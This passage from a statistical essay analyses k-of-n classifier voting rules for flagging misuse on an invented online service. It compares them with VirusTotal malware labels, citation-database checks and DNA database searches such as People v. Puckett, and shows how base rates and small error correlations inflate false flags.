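| 7 | 353 | 340 | 51% |
| 10 | 617 | 1,138 | 35% |
| 20 | 965 | 10,035 | 8.8% |
| 40 | 1,000 | 74,966 | 1.3% |

No individual classifier gets worse, and the share of misusers caught rises at every step, so a team that tracks only its catch rate would see steady progress.

Malware researchers face a related problem in choosing k. The website VirusTotal runs a file through about 60 antivirus scanners, and researchers often label an Android app as malicious if at least k of them flag it. In *Maat*, Salem, Banescu and Pretschner (2020) found published work using thresholds of one scanner, four scanners and half the scanners. They tested several thresholds on apps they had analysed by hand. For apps made in 2019, thresholds of three or four scanners gave more accurate labels than thresholds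 of one scanner or half of them, but the accuracy of the rules fluctuated over just four months.

A fixed threshold on VirusTotal can become too strict or too loose because VirusTotal keeps adding and removing scanners. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) describes changes within as little as two months, including the removal of a scanner that had correctly identified some apps as malicious. Salem and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot rely on a fixed threshold for long.

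A threshold of three or four out of 60 would not work for the invented service, where k = 4 can carry at most 24 classifiers. Such thresholds can work for apps partly because malware is much more common among apps than misuse is in the service. *MH-1M* (2025), a collection of 1.34 million Android apps, labels 8.9% of them as malware, so the odds against malware are about 10 to 1, compared with 10,000 to 1 against misuse in the invented service.

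Requiring a fixed share of the classifiers to fire does not solve the problem either. A rule that required half of the 20 classifiers to fire would catch only 48 of the 1,000 misusers. The k that keeps most flags correct rises much more slowly than n. It is 43% of the classifiers at n = 7 but only 8% at n = 73. It is safer to recalculate k from the binomial tail whenever the classifiers or their error rates change.

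### When misusers set off only the relevant classifiers

The figures for misusers caught rest on another generous assumption, that every classifier has a 30% chance of firing on every misuser. If the classifiers are built to detect different kinds of misuse, someone writing malware is unlikely to set off the one for biological weapons.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three security scanners on 67,453 "skills", packages of instructions and code that an AI agent can install. Only 468 skills set off all three scanners, and 81.9% of the flagged skills set off just one. One scanner checks the bundled files against antivirus engines, while another reads the instructions for risky permissions and behaviour. The registry's automated review judged 206 skills malicious. The antivirus scanner had flagged 150 of them and the instruction reader 14, so a rule that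 required both would have caught at most 14. The exact shares are uncertain because the published labels come from this automated review, not from people, and the review received the scanners' results as input.

The service's 4-of-20 rule could perform much worse if each classifier detects only certain kinds of misuse. Suppose only five of the 20 classifiers are relevant to any given misuser, and the other 15 fire on that person 1% of the time, the same rate as for anyone else. The rule would then catch 52 misusers instead of 893. It would still produce 426 false flags, because nothing has changed for innocent users, so precision would fall from 68% to 11%. With classifiers this specialised, it makes more sense for a company to count several signals of the same kind of misuse than to count across all 20.

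### Three databases voting on citations

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a test of software for spotting fake references, shows the trade-off on real data. Language models sometimes invent references, and academic conferences have begun to screen papers for them. In the test, language models with access to publication databases tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. This 1-of-n rule works badly because each database is missing many genuine papers.

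They removed the language model to isolate the effect of the rule. They looked up 1,119 references in three databases (CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv) and counted a reference as found if a database held a sufficiently similar title. They applied three rules to the same search results. The last column of the table gives the precision each rule would have if 2% of references were faulty, the rate they consider realistic for a conference.

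| Rule | Genuine references flagged | Faulty references flagged | Precision at a 2% base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any database lacks it (1 of 3) | 72.9% | 83.5% | 2.3% |
| Most databases lack it (2 of 3) | 20.1% | 41.7% | 4.1% |
| All databases lack it (3 of 3) | 4.9% | 25.1% | 9.5% |

Moving from "any" to "all" cuts the false-positive rate by a factor of 15 and the detection rate by a factor of about three. Part of the detection is lost because many of the faulty references give a real title with the wrong authors or venue, and a title search finds those in the databases. Kim and colleagues warn that the exact rates depend on their title-matching method, and they put more weight on the order of the three rules.

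The entry condition explains why even the strictest rule falls well short of 50% precision. On average, each of the three databases lacks about 33% of the genuine references and 50% of the faulty ones, so q/p is only about 1.5, compared with 30 in the invented service. At a 2% base rate, the odds against a reference being faulty are 49 to 1. If databases like these were independent, most of a rule's flags could be correct only if it required a reference to be missing from at least ten of them. With exactly ten databases, that rule would catch about 1 in 1,000 faulty references.

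The results also hint that the databases are not independent. If three independent databases each lacked 33% of the genuine references, all three would lack the same reference about 3.5% of the time, or less often if their rates were unequal but had the same average. The measured figure was 4.9%. With only about 500 genuine references in the test, the difference is roughly seven references and could be chance, but it would also make sense if an obscure paper missing from one database were more likely to be missing from the others.

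## What a flag found by searching everyone says about one account

In the invented service, a rule that requires five of 20 classifiers to fire flags about 14 innocent accounts, which is how many customers the company will wrongly accuse. A customer who has just lost access wants to know how likely it is that this particular flagged account is innocent. Forensic statisticians argued about DNA matches for more than a decade, partly because it is easy to mistake one of these quantities for the other.

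### The case for discounting a match

Donnelly and Friedman (1999), in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, distinguish two ways of finding a match. In a confirmation case, an eyewitness or some other evidence leads the police to a suspect, and they test the suspect's DNA. In a trawl, the police have no suspect and search a whole database for anyone who matches. The dispute was whether the same match is weaker evidence when it comes from a trawl.

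A committee of the US National Research Council argued in 1996 that a DNA match is weaker evidence when it is found by searching a database. The National Academies' *Statistical Issues* explains the committee's reasoning with coins. If someone tosses 20 coins once and they all land heads, which has a probability of about 1 in a million, there is good reason to suspect the coins. If someone repeats the experiment a million times, getting 20 heads at some point is no surprise. The committee considered a database search to be the same kind of repetition, since each profile could match by coincidence. It therefore recommended multiplying the random match probability by the number of profiles searched. With a database of 1,000 people, a match probability of 1 in a million would be presented to the jury as 1 in 1,000.

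Anders Stockmarr, a biostatistician in Copenhagen, defended the same discount in 1999 using likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Stockmarr objected that nobody could have formed the hypothesis "this man is the source" before the search produced his name (Storvik and Egeland, 2006, *The DNA database search controversy revisited*). He replaced it with one that the police could have stated in advance, "the source is in the database". If the search finds exactly one match, the likelihood ratio for this hypothesis is 1/(D × p), where D is the number of profiles and p is the random match probability, so the evidence gets weaker as the database grows.

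### The case against

Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search*, reached the opposite conclusion. A court is trying one person, and the DNA evidence is that this person matches and no one else in the database does. The match is worth 1/p, the same as in a confirmation case. The non-matches strengthen the evidence slightly because they rule out other people who might have been the source.

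They supported this with several examples. Suppose a shaky eyewitness leads the police to a man whose DNA then matches, or a database trawl finds the man first and the police then discover the eyewitness. Both juries hear the same evidence, so it is hard to see why they should reach different conclusions. Discounting would also give defence lawyers an odd tactic. A lawyer whose client had matched in a confirmation case could demand a search of every available database and, if it found nobody else, argue that the evidence was now much weaker.

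Their most telling example is a database of everyone on Earth. If exactly one person matches and the laboratory has made no mistakes, that person must be the source. But such a search is certain to find a match, so the discounting argument implies that the match proves nothing.

### Two likelihood ratios, one answer

Suppose that 1,000,000 people are equally likely to have left a DNA sample, and 100,000 of them are in the database. The random match probability is 1 in a million, and the search finds exactly one match. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the search equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

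| | "The matching person is the source" | "The source is in the database" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Odds before the search | 1 to 999,999 | 1 to 9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1,111,110 | 10 |
| Odds after the search | 10 to 9 | 10 to 9 |
| Probability after the search | 53% | 53% |

The likelihood ratios differ by a factor of about 111,000, but the starting odds differ by the same factor. The search rules out everyone else in the database, so if the source is in the database, it is the person who matched. The two hypotheses are therefore equivalent after the search.

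Both likelihood ratios are therefore correct, but either gives a wrong answer when combined with the wrong starting odds. A juror who applied Stockmarr's 10 to one person's odds of 1 to 999,999 would put the chance of guilt at about 1 in 100,000. A juror who mistook the other ratio, 1,111,110, for the odds of guilt would be almost certain the person was guilty. The National Research Council's chapter calls this second mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

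A direct count gives the same 53%. In 1,000 investigations like this one, the source is in the database 100 times. In about 90 of those, the search matches only the source, and in the other ten or so it also matches someone innocent. In the remaining 900, the source is not in the database, and about 81 searches match a single innocent person. Of the roughly 171 searches that find exactly one match, about 90 find the right person.

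About 8% of all the searches point to a lone innocent person, but among searches with a single match, 47% do. Storvik and Egeland derive both as error rates and argue that the 47% is the relevant one, because a search with no match sends nobody to trial. The 8% is analogous to a classifier's false-positive rate, and the 47% to the share of flagged accounts that are innocent.

If the database grows to 500,000 people, the expected number of innocent matches rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per search. But if a search finds exactly one match, the probability that the matching person is the source rises from 53% to 67%, because only 500,000 possible sources remain untested. The formula is 1/(1 + (S − D) × p), where S is the number of possible sources, D is the number of people in the database, and p is the probability that an innocent person matches.

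Most specialists side with Balding and Donnelly. *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings* (2012) calls their view the most common and best supported, although it notes that some professional bodies have recommended otherwise. Slooten and Meester (2012), in *Forensic identification*, point out that the mathematical dispute disappears if everyone uses the final probability, which is the same for any reasonable choice of hypotheses. The dispute is harder to avoid in court, because experts are supposed to report the likelihood ratio and leave the starting odds to the jury. Balding and Donnelly's ratio depends on how likely it was that the source was in the database, so an expert can't calculate it without assuming something about the starting odds.

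### People v. Puckett

The best-known courtroom test of this question is the 1972 murder of Diana Sylvester, a 22-year-old nurse in San Francisco. Californian police reopened the case with a badly deteriorated DNA sample, and the only match in the state's database was John Puckett, who had committed two rapes and a sexual assault in 1977. Ayres and Nalebuff's *The Rule of Probabilities* puts the database at 338,711 profiles, which gives the 0.31 expected innocent matches calculated earlier.

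In 2008 the jury heard that the chance of a coincidental match was 1 in 1.1 million, and the three women Puckett had attacked testified. According to Washington Monthly's *DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (2010), the judge barred the defence from revealing that a database search had identified Puckett and from presenting the competing figure of 1 in 3, which he called "essentially irrelevant". During deliberations, the jurors sent a note asking how Puckett had become a person of interest. The judge refused to tell them, and they convicted him of first-degree murder. One juror later told a reporter that "of course" the 1 in 3 figure "would have changed things".

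The 1 in 3 figure is roughly the chance that the search would turn up somebody innocent, not the chance that Puckett was innocent. The 1 in 1.1 million figure is the random match probability. As Humes (2009) explains in *Guilt by the Numbers*, both figures are accurate but measure different things. The magazine blurred this difference when it called 1 in 3 the actual chance of a false match "in Puckett's case".

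The prosecutor came closer to the right question, perhaps unintentionally, when he told the jury that California had about nine million men in 1972, so only eight or nine of them would have had the profile, and Puckett was one. On that evidence alone, Puckett had about a 1 in 9 chance of being the source, so the prosecution needed other evidence to distinguish him from the rest.

His criminal record was some of that evidence, but it was weaker than it looked. The database then held only sex offenders and violent criminals, so any innocent man found in it would also have had a serious record. The specific similarities between his earlier crimes and this one were more informative. But in 1972 the police had suspected another man, an escaped psychiatric patient named Robert Baker, whose van contained a parking ticket spattered with blood of Sylvester's type. The judge kept the evidence about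 Baker from the jury as well.

Ayres and Nalebuff thought that the evidence, correctly presented, still strongly favoured guilt. An eyewitness had seen a white man, so a match to a woman, or to someone who was a child in 1972, would have been an obvious coincidence. Removing such people leaves an estimated 35,325 plausible suspects in the database and 0.032 expected innocent matches, which gives Stockmarr's hypothesis a likelihood ratio of about 31. If there was an even chance before the search that one of those men was the killer, the probability that Puckett was the source is 97%. If that chance was 10%, the probability is 78%, and if it was 1%, the probability is 24%.

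The judge was right that the 1 in 3 figure did not measure Puckett's guilt, but hiding the search did more harm than hiding the figure. Jurors who hear about a DNA match will assume that something else led the police to the suspect, and so will start with much higher odds than such a search justifies. The judge seems to have had second thoughts. Humes reports that during deliberations the judge asked both sides to agree on a statement giving jurors the alternative estimate, but the lawyers could not settle the wording.

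Other Californian judges also preferred the simple match probability. In 2006 an appeal court wrote, "The database is not on trial. Only the defendant is." Twenty-five statisticians then signed a letter telling the state's Supreme Court that jurors must take the search into account. In 2008 the Supreme Court backed the prosecution's use of the simple match probability, but a footnote allowed that a statistic accounting for the search might be appropriate in some cases. Kaye (2008), in *Rounding Up the Usual Suspects*, agreed with the outcome of the earlier appeal rulings but thought their reasoning had no persuasive value, because the judges had avoided the scientific dispute. Puckett died in July 2010, before the courts decided his appeal.

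### A growing service

A monitor that runs its classifiers on every account is trawling. Doubling both the misusers and the innocent customers doubles both the true and the false flags, so precision stays the same. But the number of innocent people flagged grows with the service. The next table applies the 4-of-20 rule to the invented service and to two ways it could grow tenfold.

| | 10 million accounts, 1,000 misusers | 100 million accounts, 10,000 misusers | 100 million accounts, 1,000 misusers |
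| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misusers flagged | 893 | 8,929 | 893 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | 426 | 4,262 | 4,262 |
| Precision | 68% | 68% | 17% |

If the share of misusers stays the same, each flag is as likely to be correct as before, but the company wrongly flags ten times as many people. A company that reports only its precision would show no change, even though it would receive ten times as many justified appeals. If all the new customers are innocent, precision also falls, because only 1 in 100,000 customers is now a misuser.

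Under the 5-of-20 rule, an innocent account has about a 1 in 731,000 chance of being flagged, but about 1 in 57 flagged accounts is innocent. A company could truthfully quote the first figure to a customer it had banned. The figure would sound conclusive and could mislead the customer, as the 1 in 1.1 million figure could mislead jurors.

### An account at the threshold

Even 1 in 57 is too favourable to the company when an account has only just reached the threshold. It averages over all the flagged accounts, including those with eight or nine firings. For one account, the company should use the likelihood ratio for the exact number of firings, j:

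(q/p)ʲ × ((1 − q)/(1 − p))²⁰⁻ʲ

Each classifier that fires multiplies the odds of misuse by 30, and each one that stays silent multiplies them by about 0.71. If five fire and 15 stay silent, the odds are multiplied by 24.3 million × 0.0055, or about 134,000. The odds before monitoring were 1 to 9,999, so they are about 13 to 1 afterwards.

| Exact number of firings | Misusers | Innocent accounts | Odds of misuse | Share who are misusers |
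| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 72 | 9,609 | 1 to 134 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 130 | 412 | 1 to 3.2 | 24% |
| 5 | 179 | 13 | 13 to 1 | 93% |
| 6 | 192 | 0.3 | 569 to 1 | 99.8% |

Among all the accounts that the 5-of-20 rule flags, the odds are about 56 to 1 in favor of misuse. Among those with exactly five firings, the odds are 13 to 1, so about 1 in 14 is innocent. Nearly all the innocent accounts that the rule flags have exactly five firings.

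The gap matters more under the 4-of-20 rule. Its overall precision is 68%, but an account with exactly four firings is three times as likely to be innocent as to be a misuser. Accounts with more firings raise the average. If the company wants misuse to be more likely than not for every account it acts on, it has to require five firings.

A DNA database that reports matches by count can hide the same difference. INTERPOL's database returns a hit only when at least six loci fully match, according to *A Fast-Fourier-Transform-Based Dynamic Likelihood Ratio Framework for Controlling False Positives*, so a six-locus match and a twelve-locus match both qualify. An investigator who knows only that there was a hit is missing much of the evidence, and so is a reviewer who knows only that an account reached the alert threshold.

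The starting odds matter as much for accounts as they did for Puckett. Three firings have a likelihood ratio of about 75. If the monitor alone picked out the account, the odds after three firings are still 134 to 1 in favour of innocence. If a fraud victim had already named the account, and such reports are right one time in ten, the same three firings bring the odds to about 8 to 1 in favour of misuse. The second account is a confirmation case, and a threshold designed for a trawl would miss it.

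### One source, many misusers

If only one person left a crime-scene sample, each person's test result changes the probability that anyone else left it. In the example with a million possible sources, a second match in the database would cut the first person's probability from 53% to 34%, since at least one of the two must be innocent. But any number of accounts can belong to misusers, so if two accounts each have five firings, each remains at 13 to 1. Clearing other accounts doesn't make a flagged one more suspicious either, as long as the company already knows the base rate and users act independently. Balding and Donnelly's finding that excluding other people slightly strengthens the case against a matching suspect therefore doesn't apply to accounts.

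One of Balding's defences of database searches doesn't carry over either. Storvik and Egeland report his argument that testing many people creates no statistical problem, because only one of the hypotheses about who left the sample can be true. In the invented service, 1,000 such hypotheses are true, and the company makes hundreds of decisions about them. It has to justify each decision by the odds for that account, but it is also responsible for the total number of customers it wrongly flags. The National Research Council's multiplication gives the wrong answer about one suspect, but it is the right way to estimate that total. (A company looking for the single account behind a known attack is back in the position of the police, and the DNA formula applies.)

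Police can also check a doubtful DNA match with further testing, an option a monitor may lack. An earlier National Research Council committee recommended in 1992 that laboratories treat a database match only as a reason to test more loci, and that jurors hear only the new results. Donnelly and Friedman show that this discards a lot of evidence. If the original match has a probability of 1 in 10 million and the new loci add an independent 1 in a million, the combined figure is 1 in 10 trillion, but jurors would hear only 1 in a million. The extra test is still valuable, because a chance match is very unlikely to pass it.

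Further testing requires enough DNA, however. Puckett's sample gave usable results at only five and a half loci, and the laboratory's tests used it up, so the defence could not check the result. A company that has already run all its classifiers on an account has a similar problem. A reviewer can read the flagged conversations, but they are the same conversations that set off the classifiers, and an innocent request that triggers a classifier may look suspicious to a person too. The company can get fresh evidence only if it leaves the account open and watches what the user does next, which risks letting a real misuser continue.

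## How correlation changes the number of false flags

The 5-of-20 rule produces only 14 false flags in the invented service because we assume that one classifier misfiring on an innocent account doesn't change the chance that the others will. If false firings are even slightly correlated, at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same rule flags about 24,900 innocent accounts. To get a list made up mostly of misusers, the company would then have to set the threshold so high that it missed nearly all of them, and even that might not be enough.

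### Independence among the innocent

Conditional independence means that classifiers fire independently of one another among innocent accounts and, separately, among misusers. Only the first assumption affects the number of false flags, which can rise if classifiers tend to fire on the same innocent accounts. Classifiers should agree about misusers, because the rule catches a misuser only when several of them fire on the same account. If they fire together on misusers more often than independence predicts, the rule may catch more or fewer misusers, depending on the threshold, but it flags the same innocent accounts as before.

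The correlation between two classifiers' false firings, ρ (rho), measures that agreement. It is 0 if they misfire independently and 1 if they always misfire on the same accounts. When both have a false-positive rate of p, the share of innocent accounts that set off both is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

At ρ = 0.05, 0.0595% of innocent accounts set off both classifiers, or about 5,950 accounts instead of the 1,000 expected under independence. An engineer comparing the two classifiers' mistakes could easily overlook a correlation this small, because 94% of the 99,990 innocent accounts that set off one classifier do not set off the other.

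Misusers add to the correlation across the whole service, but with 1 misuser per 10,000 accounts, they add less than 0.001. If the company measured a correlation of 0.05 across all its traffic, nearly all of it would come from innocent accounts.

### Anywhere from zero to 400,000

Suppose the company knows each classifier's false-positive rate but nothing about how the errors overlap. It can still limit the number of false flags by counting misfires. Twenty classifiers that each misfire on 99,990 innocent accounts produce 1,999,800 misfires in total. A false flag under the 5-of-20 rule uses up at least five of them, so there can be at most 399,960 false flags, or 4% of innocent accounts. In general, the share of innocent accounts that a k-of-n rule flags cannot exceed

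n × p / k

The misfires could reach this limit if exactly five fell on each of 399,960 accounts, spread evenly over the classifiers. They could also produce no false flags, if no two classifiers misfired on the same account. The 14 false flags under independence are very close to the bottom of this range.

Statisticians know the limit as a result about p-values. Here, a p-value is the probability that an innocent account would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Vovk, Wang and Wang, 2020) recounts Rüger's 1978 result that the kth smallest of n p-values, multiplied by n/k, is itself a valid p-value, however the tests depend on each other. No smaller multiplier is safe for every kind of dependence. If the fifth smallest of 20 p-values is 0.01, for example, the combined value is 0.04.

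Weakly correlated classifiers can produce more false flags than identical ones. If all 20 classifiers were copies of one program, they would misfire on the same 99,990 accounts, and the company would get 99,990 false flags whether it required one firing or 20. The arrangement that produces 399,960 false flags at k = 5 gives four times as many, although the correlation between any two classifiers is only about 0.2. Copies flag fewer accounts because all 20 misfire on the same account when five misfires would be enough to flag it.

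To guarantee that most flags from the 5-of-20 rule were correct even in the worst case, with the same 762 misusers caught, a company would need each classifier to misfire on no more than about 1 innocent account in 52,000. That is stricter than the 1 in 33,000 that a single classifier would need if it worked alone.

Vovk and colleagues point out that a combined p-value that relies on independence tests both the hypothesis of interest and independence itself, so a tiny value may mean only that independence is false. Similarly, five firings on one account may reflect correlated errors rather than misuse. They also cite the statistician I. J. Good's 1958 distinction between tests "in series", which may rest on separate bodies of evidence, and tests "in parallel", which all use the same evidence. Classifiers that read the same conversations are tests in parallel, for which independence is hardest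 to defend.

### Some accounts are more prone than others

To estimate false flags between the independent case and the worst case, the company needs a model of how misfires cluster. In the simplest model, each innocent account has its own proneness, the probability that any one classifier misfires on it. Given an account's proneness, the classifiers misfire independently. But an account that has set off one classifier is probably prone, so it is more likely to set off the next.

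The beta-binomial model assumes that proneness varies between accounts according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, use it for the repeated answers of a language model, which tend to be right or wrong together. The distribution has two parameters, α and β, which fix the average proneness and the correlation:

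p = α / (α + β) and ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1)

For p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, α is 0.19 and β is 18.81. About half of the innocent accounts then have a proneness below 0.1%, so they would almost never set off anything, while about 1 in 75 has a proneness above 10%. The probability that exactly j of n classifiers fire on an innocent account is

C(n, j) × B(j + α, n − j + β) / B(α, β)

C(n, j) is again the number of ways to choose j of the n classifiers, and B is the beta function, which most statistical software includes. When ρ is close to zero, the formula gives almost the same results as the binomial formula.

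An equivalent way to describe the model is to run the classifiers one at a time. If the first j have all fired on an innocent account, the probability that the next one fires is

(j × ρ + (1 − ρ) × p) / (1 + (j − 1) × ρ)

| Classifiers that have already fired | Chance that the next one fires if ρ = 0 | Chance if ρ = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 6% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 1% | 15% |
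| 4 | 1% | 18% |

Multiplying down the last column gives a probability of about 1 in 610,000 that five particular classifiers all fire on an innocent account, compared with 1 in 10 billion under independence. A correlation of 0.05 makes the second firing only six times as likely as it would be under independence, but this factor is larger for each later firing, and the factors multiply together.

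### The running example again

The next table applies the beta-binomial model to the 20 classifiers. The last column assumes that the rule catches as many misusers as it did under independence.

| Firings required (k) | False flags if ρ = 0 | False flags if ρ = 0.05 | Ratio | Precision if ρ = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,820,749 | 1,304,000 | 0.7 | 0.08% |
| 2 | 168,577 | 430,200 | 2.6 | 0.2% |
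| 3 | 10,035 | 161,800 | 16 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 426 | 63,300 | 150 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 14 | 24,900 | 1,800 | 3.0% |
| 6 | 0.3 | 9,700 | 28,000 | 5.7% |

Correlation reduces the number of false flags at k = 1. The classifiers still produce about two million misfires, because p has not changed, but more of these fall on the same accounts, so fewer innocent people have at least one misfire and more have several. A company that checked only how many accounts had any firing would find fewer than independence predicts and might conclude that its estimates were cautious.

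At higher thresholds, raising k still removes false flags when firings are correlated, but a much smaller share of them than under independence. Going from four required firings to five divides the number of false flags by 31 under independence, but by only 2.5 at ρ = 0.05. In both cases, the rule misses about 131 more misusers.

Correlation changes the odds for a single account just as much. If the classifiers were independent, the odds would be 13 to 1 that an account with exactly five firings belonged to a misuser. At ρ = 0.05, about 15,200 innocent accounts and the same 179 misusers have exactly five firings, so the odds are about 85 to 1 that the account is innocent. A reviewer who assumed independence would confidently judge these accounts to be misusers and would almost always be wrong.

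Requiring more than six firings doesn't fix the rule. Precision peaks at about 24% at k = 11 and then declines, and at that peak the rule catches only 17 of the 1,000 misusers. The result is a little better if misusers' firings are also correlated at 0.05, because some misusers are then prone to set off many classifiers. An 11-of-20 rule would then catch 69 misusers and flag about 55 innocent accounts, so most flags would be correct, but it would still miss 93% of misusers. At lower thresholds, the same correlation would reduce the number of misusers caught, for example from 762 to 674 at k = 5.

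The correlation of 0.05 is only an illustration. To show how quickly the rule deteriorates as the correlation rises, the next table gives, for each correlation, the smallest k at which most flags are correct. It assumes that signals still fire independently for misusers.

| Correlation (ρ) | False flags from the 5-of-20 rule | Smallest k with mostly correct flags | Misusers caught at that k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
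| 0 | 14 | 4 | 893 |
| 0.01 | 870 | 6 | 584 |
| 0.02 | 3,950 | 7 | 392 |
| 0.03 | 9,400 | 8 | 228 |
| 0.04 | 16,600 | 11 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 24,900 | none | none |

At a correlation of 0.01, the company can still manage by requiring two more firings, but it then misses about a third of the misusers it would otherwise catch. At 0.03, it misses more than three quarters of all misusers. Correlations that most people would round to zero can therefore determine whether the rule is useful.

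### The same correction in forensic genetics

Forensic geneticists use the same mathematics to allow for shared ancestry. The versions of a locus are called alleles, and everyone carries two per locus, one from each parent. If an allele makes up a share p of the alleles at that locus in the population, and people choose partners without regard to ancestry, the probability of inheriting two copies is p². But real populations contain subgroups in which parents are more likely to share distant ancestors, so a child is more likely to inherit the same allele from both.

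The National Research Council's 1992 report on forensic DNA recommended testing each locus for departures from the simple formula and discarding any that showed a statistically significant one. In *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996), a later committee objected that a large database can make even a trivial departure significant, so laboratories would end up discarding the loci they had measured best. The committee chose instead to assume that departures exist and correct for them. The same reasoning applies to classifiers. With millions of accounts, a company would almost certainly reject exact independence, so estimating the size of the correlation is more useful than testing whether it exists.

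The standard correction comes from Balding and Nichols, who introduced it in 1994. It uses a parameter θ (theta), which measures how much more alike two alleles are within a subgroup than across the whole population. Cowell (2015), in *Combining allele frequency uncertainty and population substructure corrections in forensic DNA calculations*, writes it out one allele at a time. The first copy has probability p. Given one copy, a second has probability θ + (1 − θ) × p, and given two, a third has probability

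(2θ + (1 − θ) × p) / (1 + θ)

This is the same formula as the one for the next classifier, with θ in place of ρ. For an allele with 1% frequency, a θ of 0.03 raises the probability of having two copies from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,500.

The formulas match exactly. Tvedebrink (2010) showed that θ can be defined as an overdispersion parameter, a measure of how much more a count varies than it would under independence. Tvedebrink, Eriksen and Morling (2014), in *The multivariate Dirichlet-multinomial distribution and its application in forensic genetics*, then showed that a computer can apply the correction as a chain of beta-binomial distributions. The beta distribution describes how an allele's frequency varies between subgroups, just as it describes how proneness varies between accounts.

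Weir calculated that raising θ from 0 to 0.03 increases the chance of a match by about 11% at the least varied of the 13 loci and 43% at the most varied. Over all 13, these increases make a match on the whole profile about ten times as likely, raising its probability from 1 in 500 trillion to 1 in 50 trillion.

Cowell gives 0.01 to 0.03 as the usual range for θ in forensic work. Weir illustrates a high value with an imaginary community in which everyone is a first cousin of everyone else. If they paired at random, θ for their children would be 1/16, or about 0.06. A correlation of 0.05 would therefore be extreme for human ancestry, but these figures don't limit how similar two classifiers can be.

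Geneticists apply θ to the alleles at each locus and then still multiply across loci. But in account monitoring, the classifiers correspond to the loci, and the correlation is between them. A tenfold correction is therefore a poor guide to how much a company should adjust its own estimates.

### Why the "effective number" of classifiers misleads

A common way to summarise correlation is to convert n correlated tests into a smaller number of independent ones. The usual formula comes from survey statistics, where people in the same household or town tend to give similar answers:

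effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied it to nine AI models that graded the same items and found that their votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. As n grows, the effective number approaches an upper limit of 1/ρ, which Yu and colleagues use to decide when further answers from a model are no longer worth collecting.

A correlation of 0.05 reduces the effective number of classifiers from 20 to about 10, but it raises false flags under the 5-of-20 rule 1,800-fold. The drop in the effective number therefore greatly understates the increase in false flags.

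The formula is correct for averaging 20 noisy measurements, where the overall spread matters. Correlation multiplies the variance of the number of firings by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ, which is 1.95 here, so the standard deviation rises by about 40%. But when a k-of-n rule produces few false flags, they come from the rare accounts with far more firings than average, and the number of those accounts can increase enormously even when the overall spread increases only a little. Kohli's panel shows the same pattern on a small scale. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

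Using the effective number of classifiers in the binomial calculation makes the estimate worse if the threshold stays at five. Ten independent classifiers would then produce about 0.2 false flags, fewer than the 14 expected from 20 independent ones. Lowering the threshold roughly in proportion, to three of ten, raises the estimate to 1,138, which is still too low by a factor of about 22.

The company's 20 classifiers produce 24,900 false flags under an "any five" rule, as many as about 93 independent classifiers would. For averaging, they are equivalent to 10 independent classifiers. Li, Yu and Li (2026) argue in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that an effective number is meaningful only for a stated target. Their panel of 32 AI judges was worth about two votes when they measured whether the judges erred together, but between four and six and a half human annotators when they measured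 how varied the judges' disagreements with people were.

### What p and ρ leave open

The beta-binomial model is usually a better guess than independence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) compared the two on 52,500 verdicts from seven language models. Each model judged ten times whether an answer to a reasoning problem agreed with the correct one. The paper estimated the models' error rates from the verdicts alone and checked the estimates against human labels.

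The method that assumed independence gave a 95% confidence range for the false-positive rate in 42 settings, and every range missed the true value. It also underestimated the models' total error rate in all 42. Correlated verdicts tend to be nearly unanimous, which looks like accuracy if the verdicts are assumed to be independent. The beta-binomial version's range contained the true false-positive rate in 31 of the 35 settings where the model accepted correct answers more often than incorrect ones. That version was still unreliable for some of the most strongly correlated verdicts.

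Even a correct value of ρ doesn't determine the number of false flags, because ρ describes pairs of classifiers and the rule depends on groups of five or more. In DNA databases, too, a single parameter can fit one count and miss another. With θ at 0.03, Weir's table of expected matches for a database the size of Arizona's gives a total of 20 pairs matching at exactly ten loci, the same number the state found. But it gives 538 pairs at exactly nine loci, where Arizona found 122. The excess of matches grew with the number of loci, as an excess caused by siblings does, and a general increase in similarity could not reproduce that pattern.

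The same mistake is possible with the invented service. Suppose 58,500 innocent accounts, about 0.6% of the total, set off each classifier 30% of the time, the same rate as misusers, and all other innocent accounts set off each one 0.83% of the time. The average false-positive rate is still 1% and the correlation is still 0.05, but the 5-of-20 rule now produces about 44,600 false flags instead of 24,900. The beta-binomial model has only about 570 innocent accounts that are at least as likely to set off a classifier as the average misuser, and this example has about a hundred times as many. Because the number of firings cannot distinguish these accounts from the 1,000 misusers, precision could not rise above 1.7% at any threshold.

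## Why different classifiers misfire on the same innocent users

Two classifiers can misfire on the same innocent account because the classifiers are alike, or because something about the user would set off almost any classifier. Classifiers that share a base model, training data or an oversensitivity to certain words tend to make the same mistakes. But a penetration tester can also set off separate classifiers for malware, phishing and password theft because their legitimate work involves all three, even if three different companies built the classifiers. Using more varied classifiers would reduce the first kind of overlap but do little about the second, which can fill a list of flagged accounts with innocent people on its own.

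### How often systems fail together

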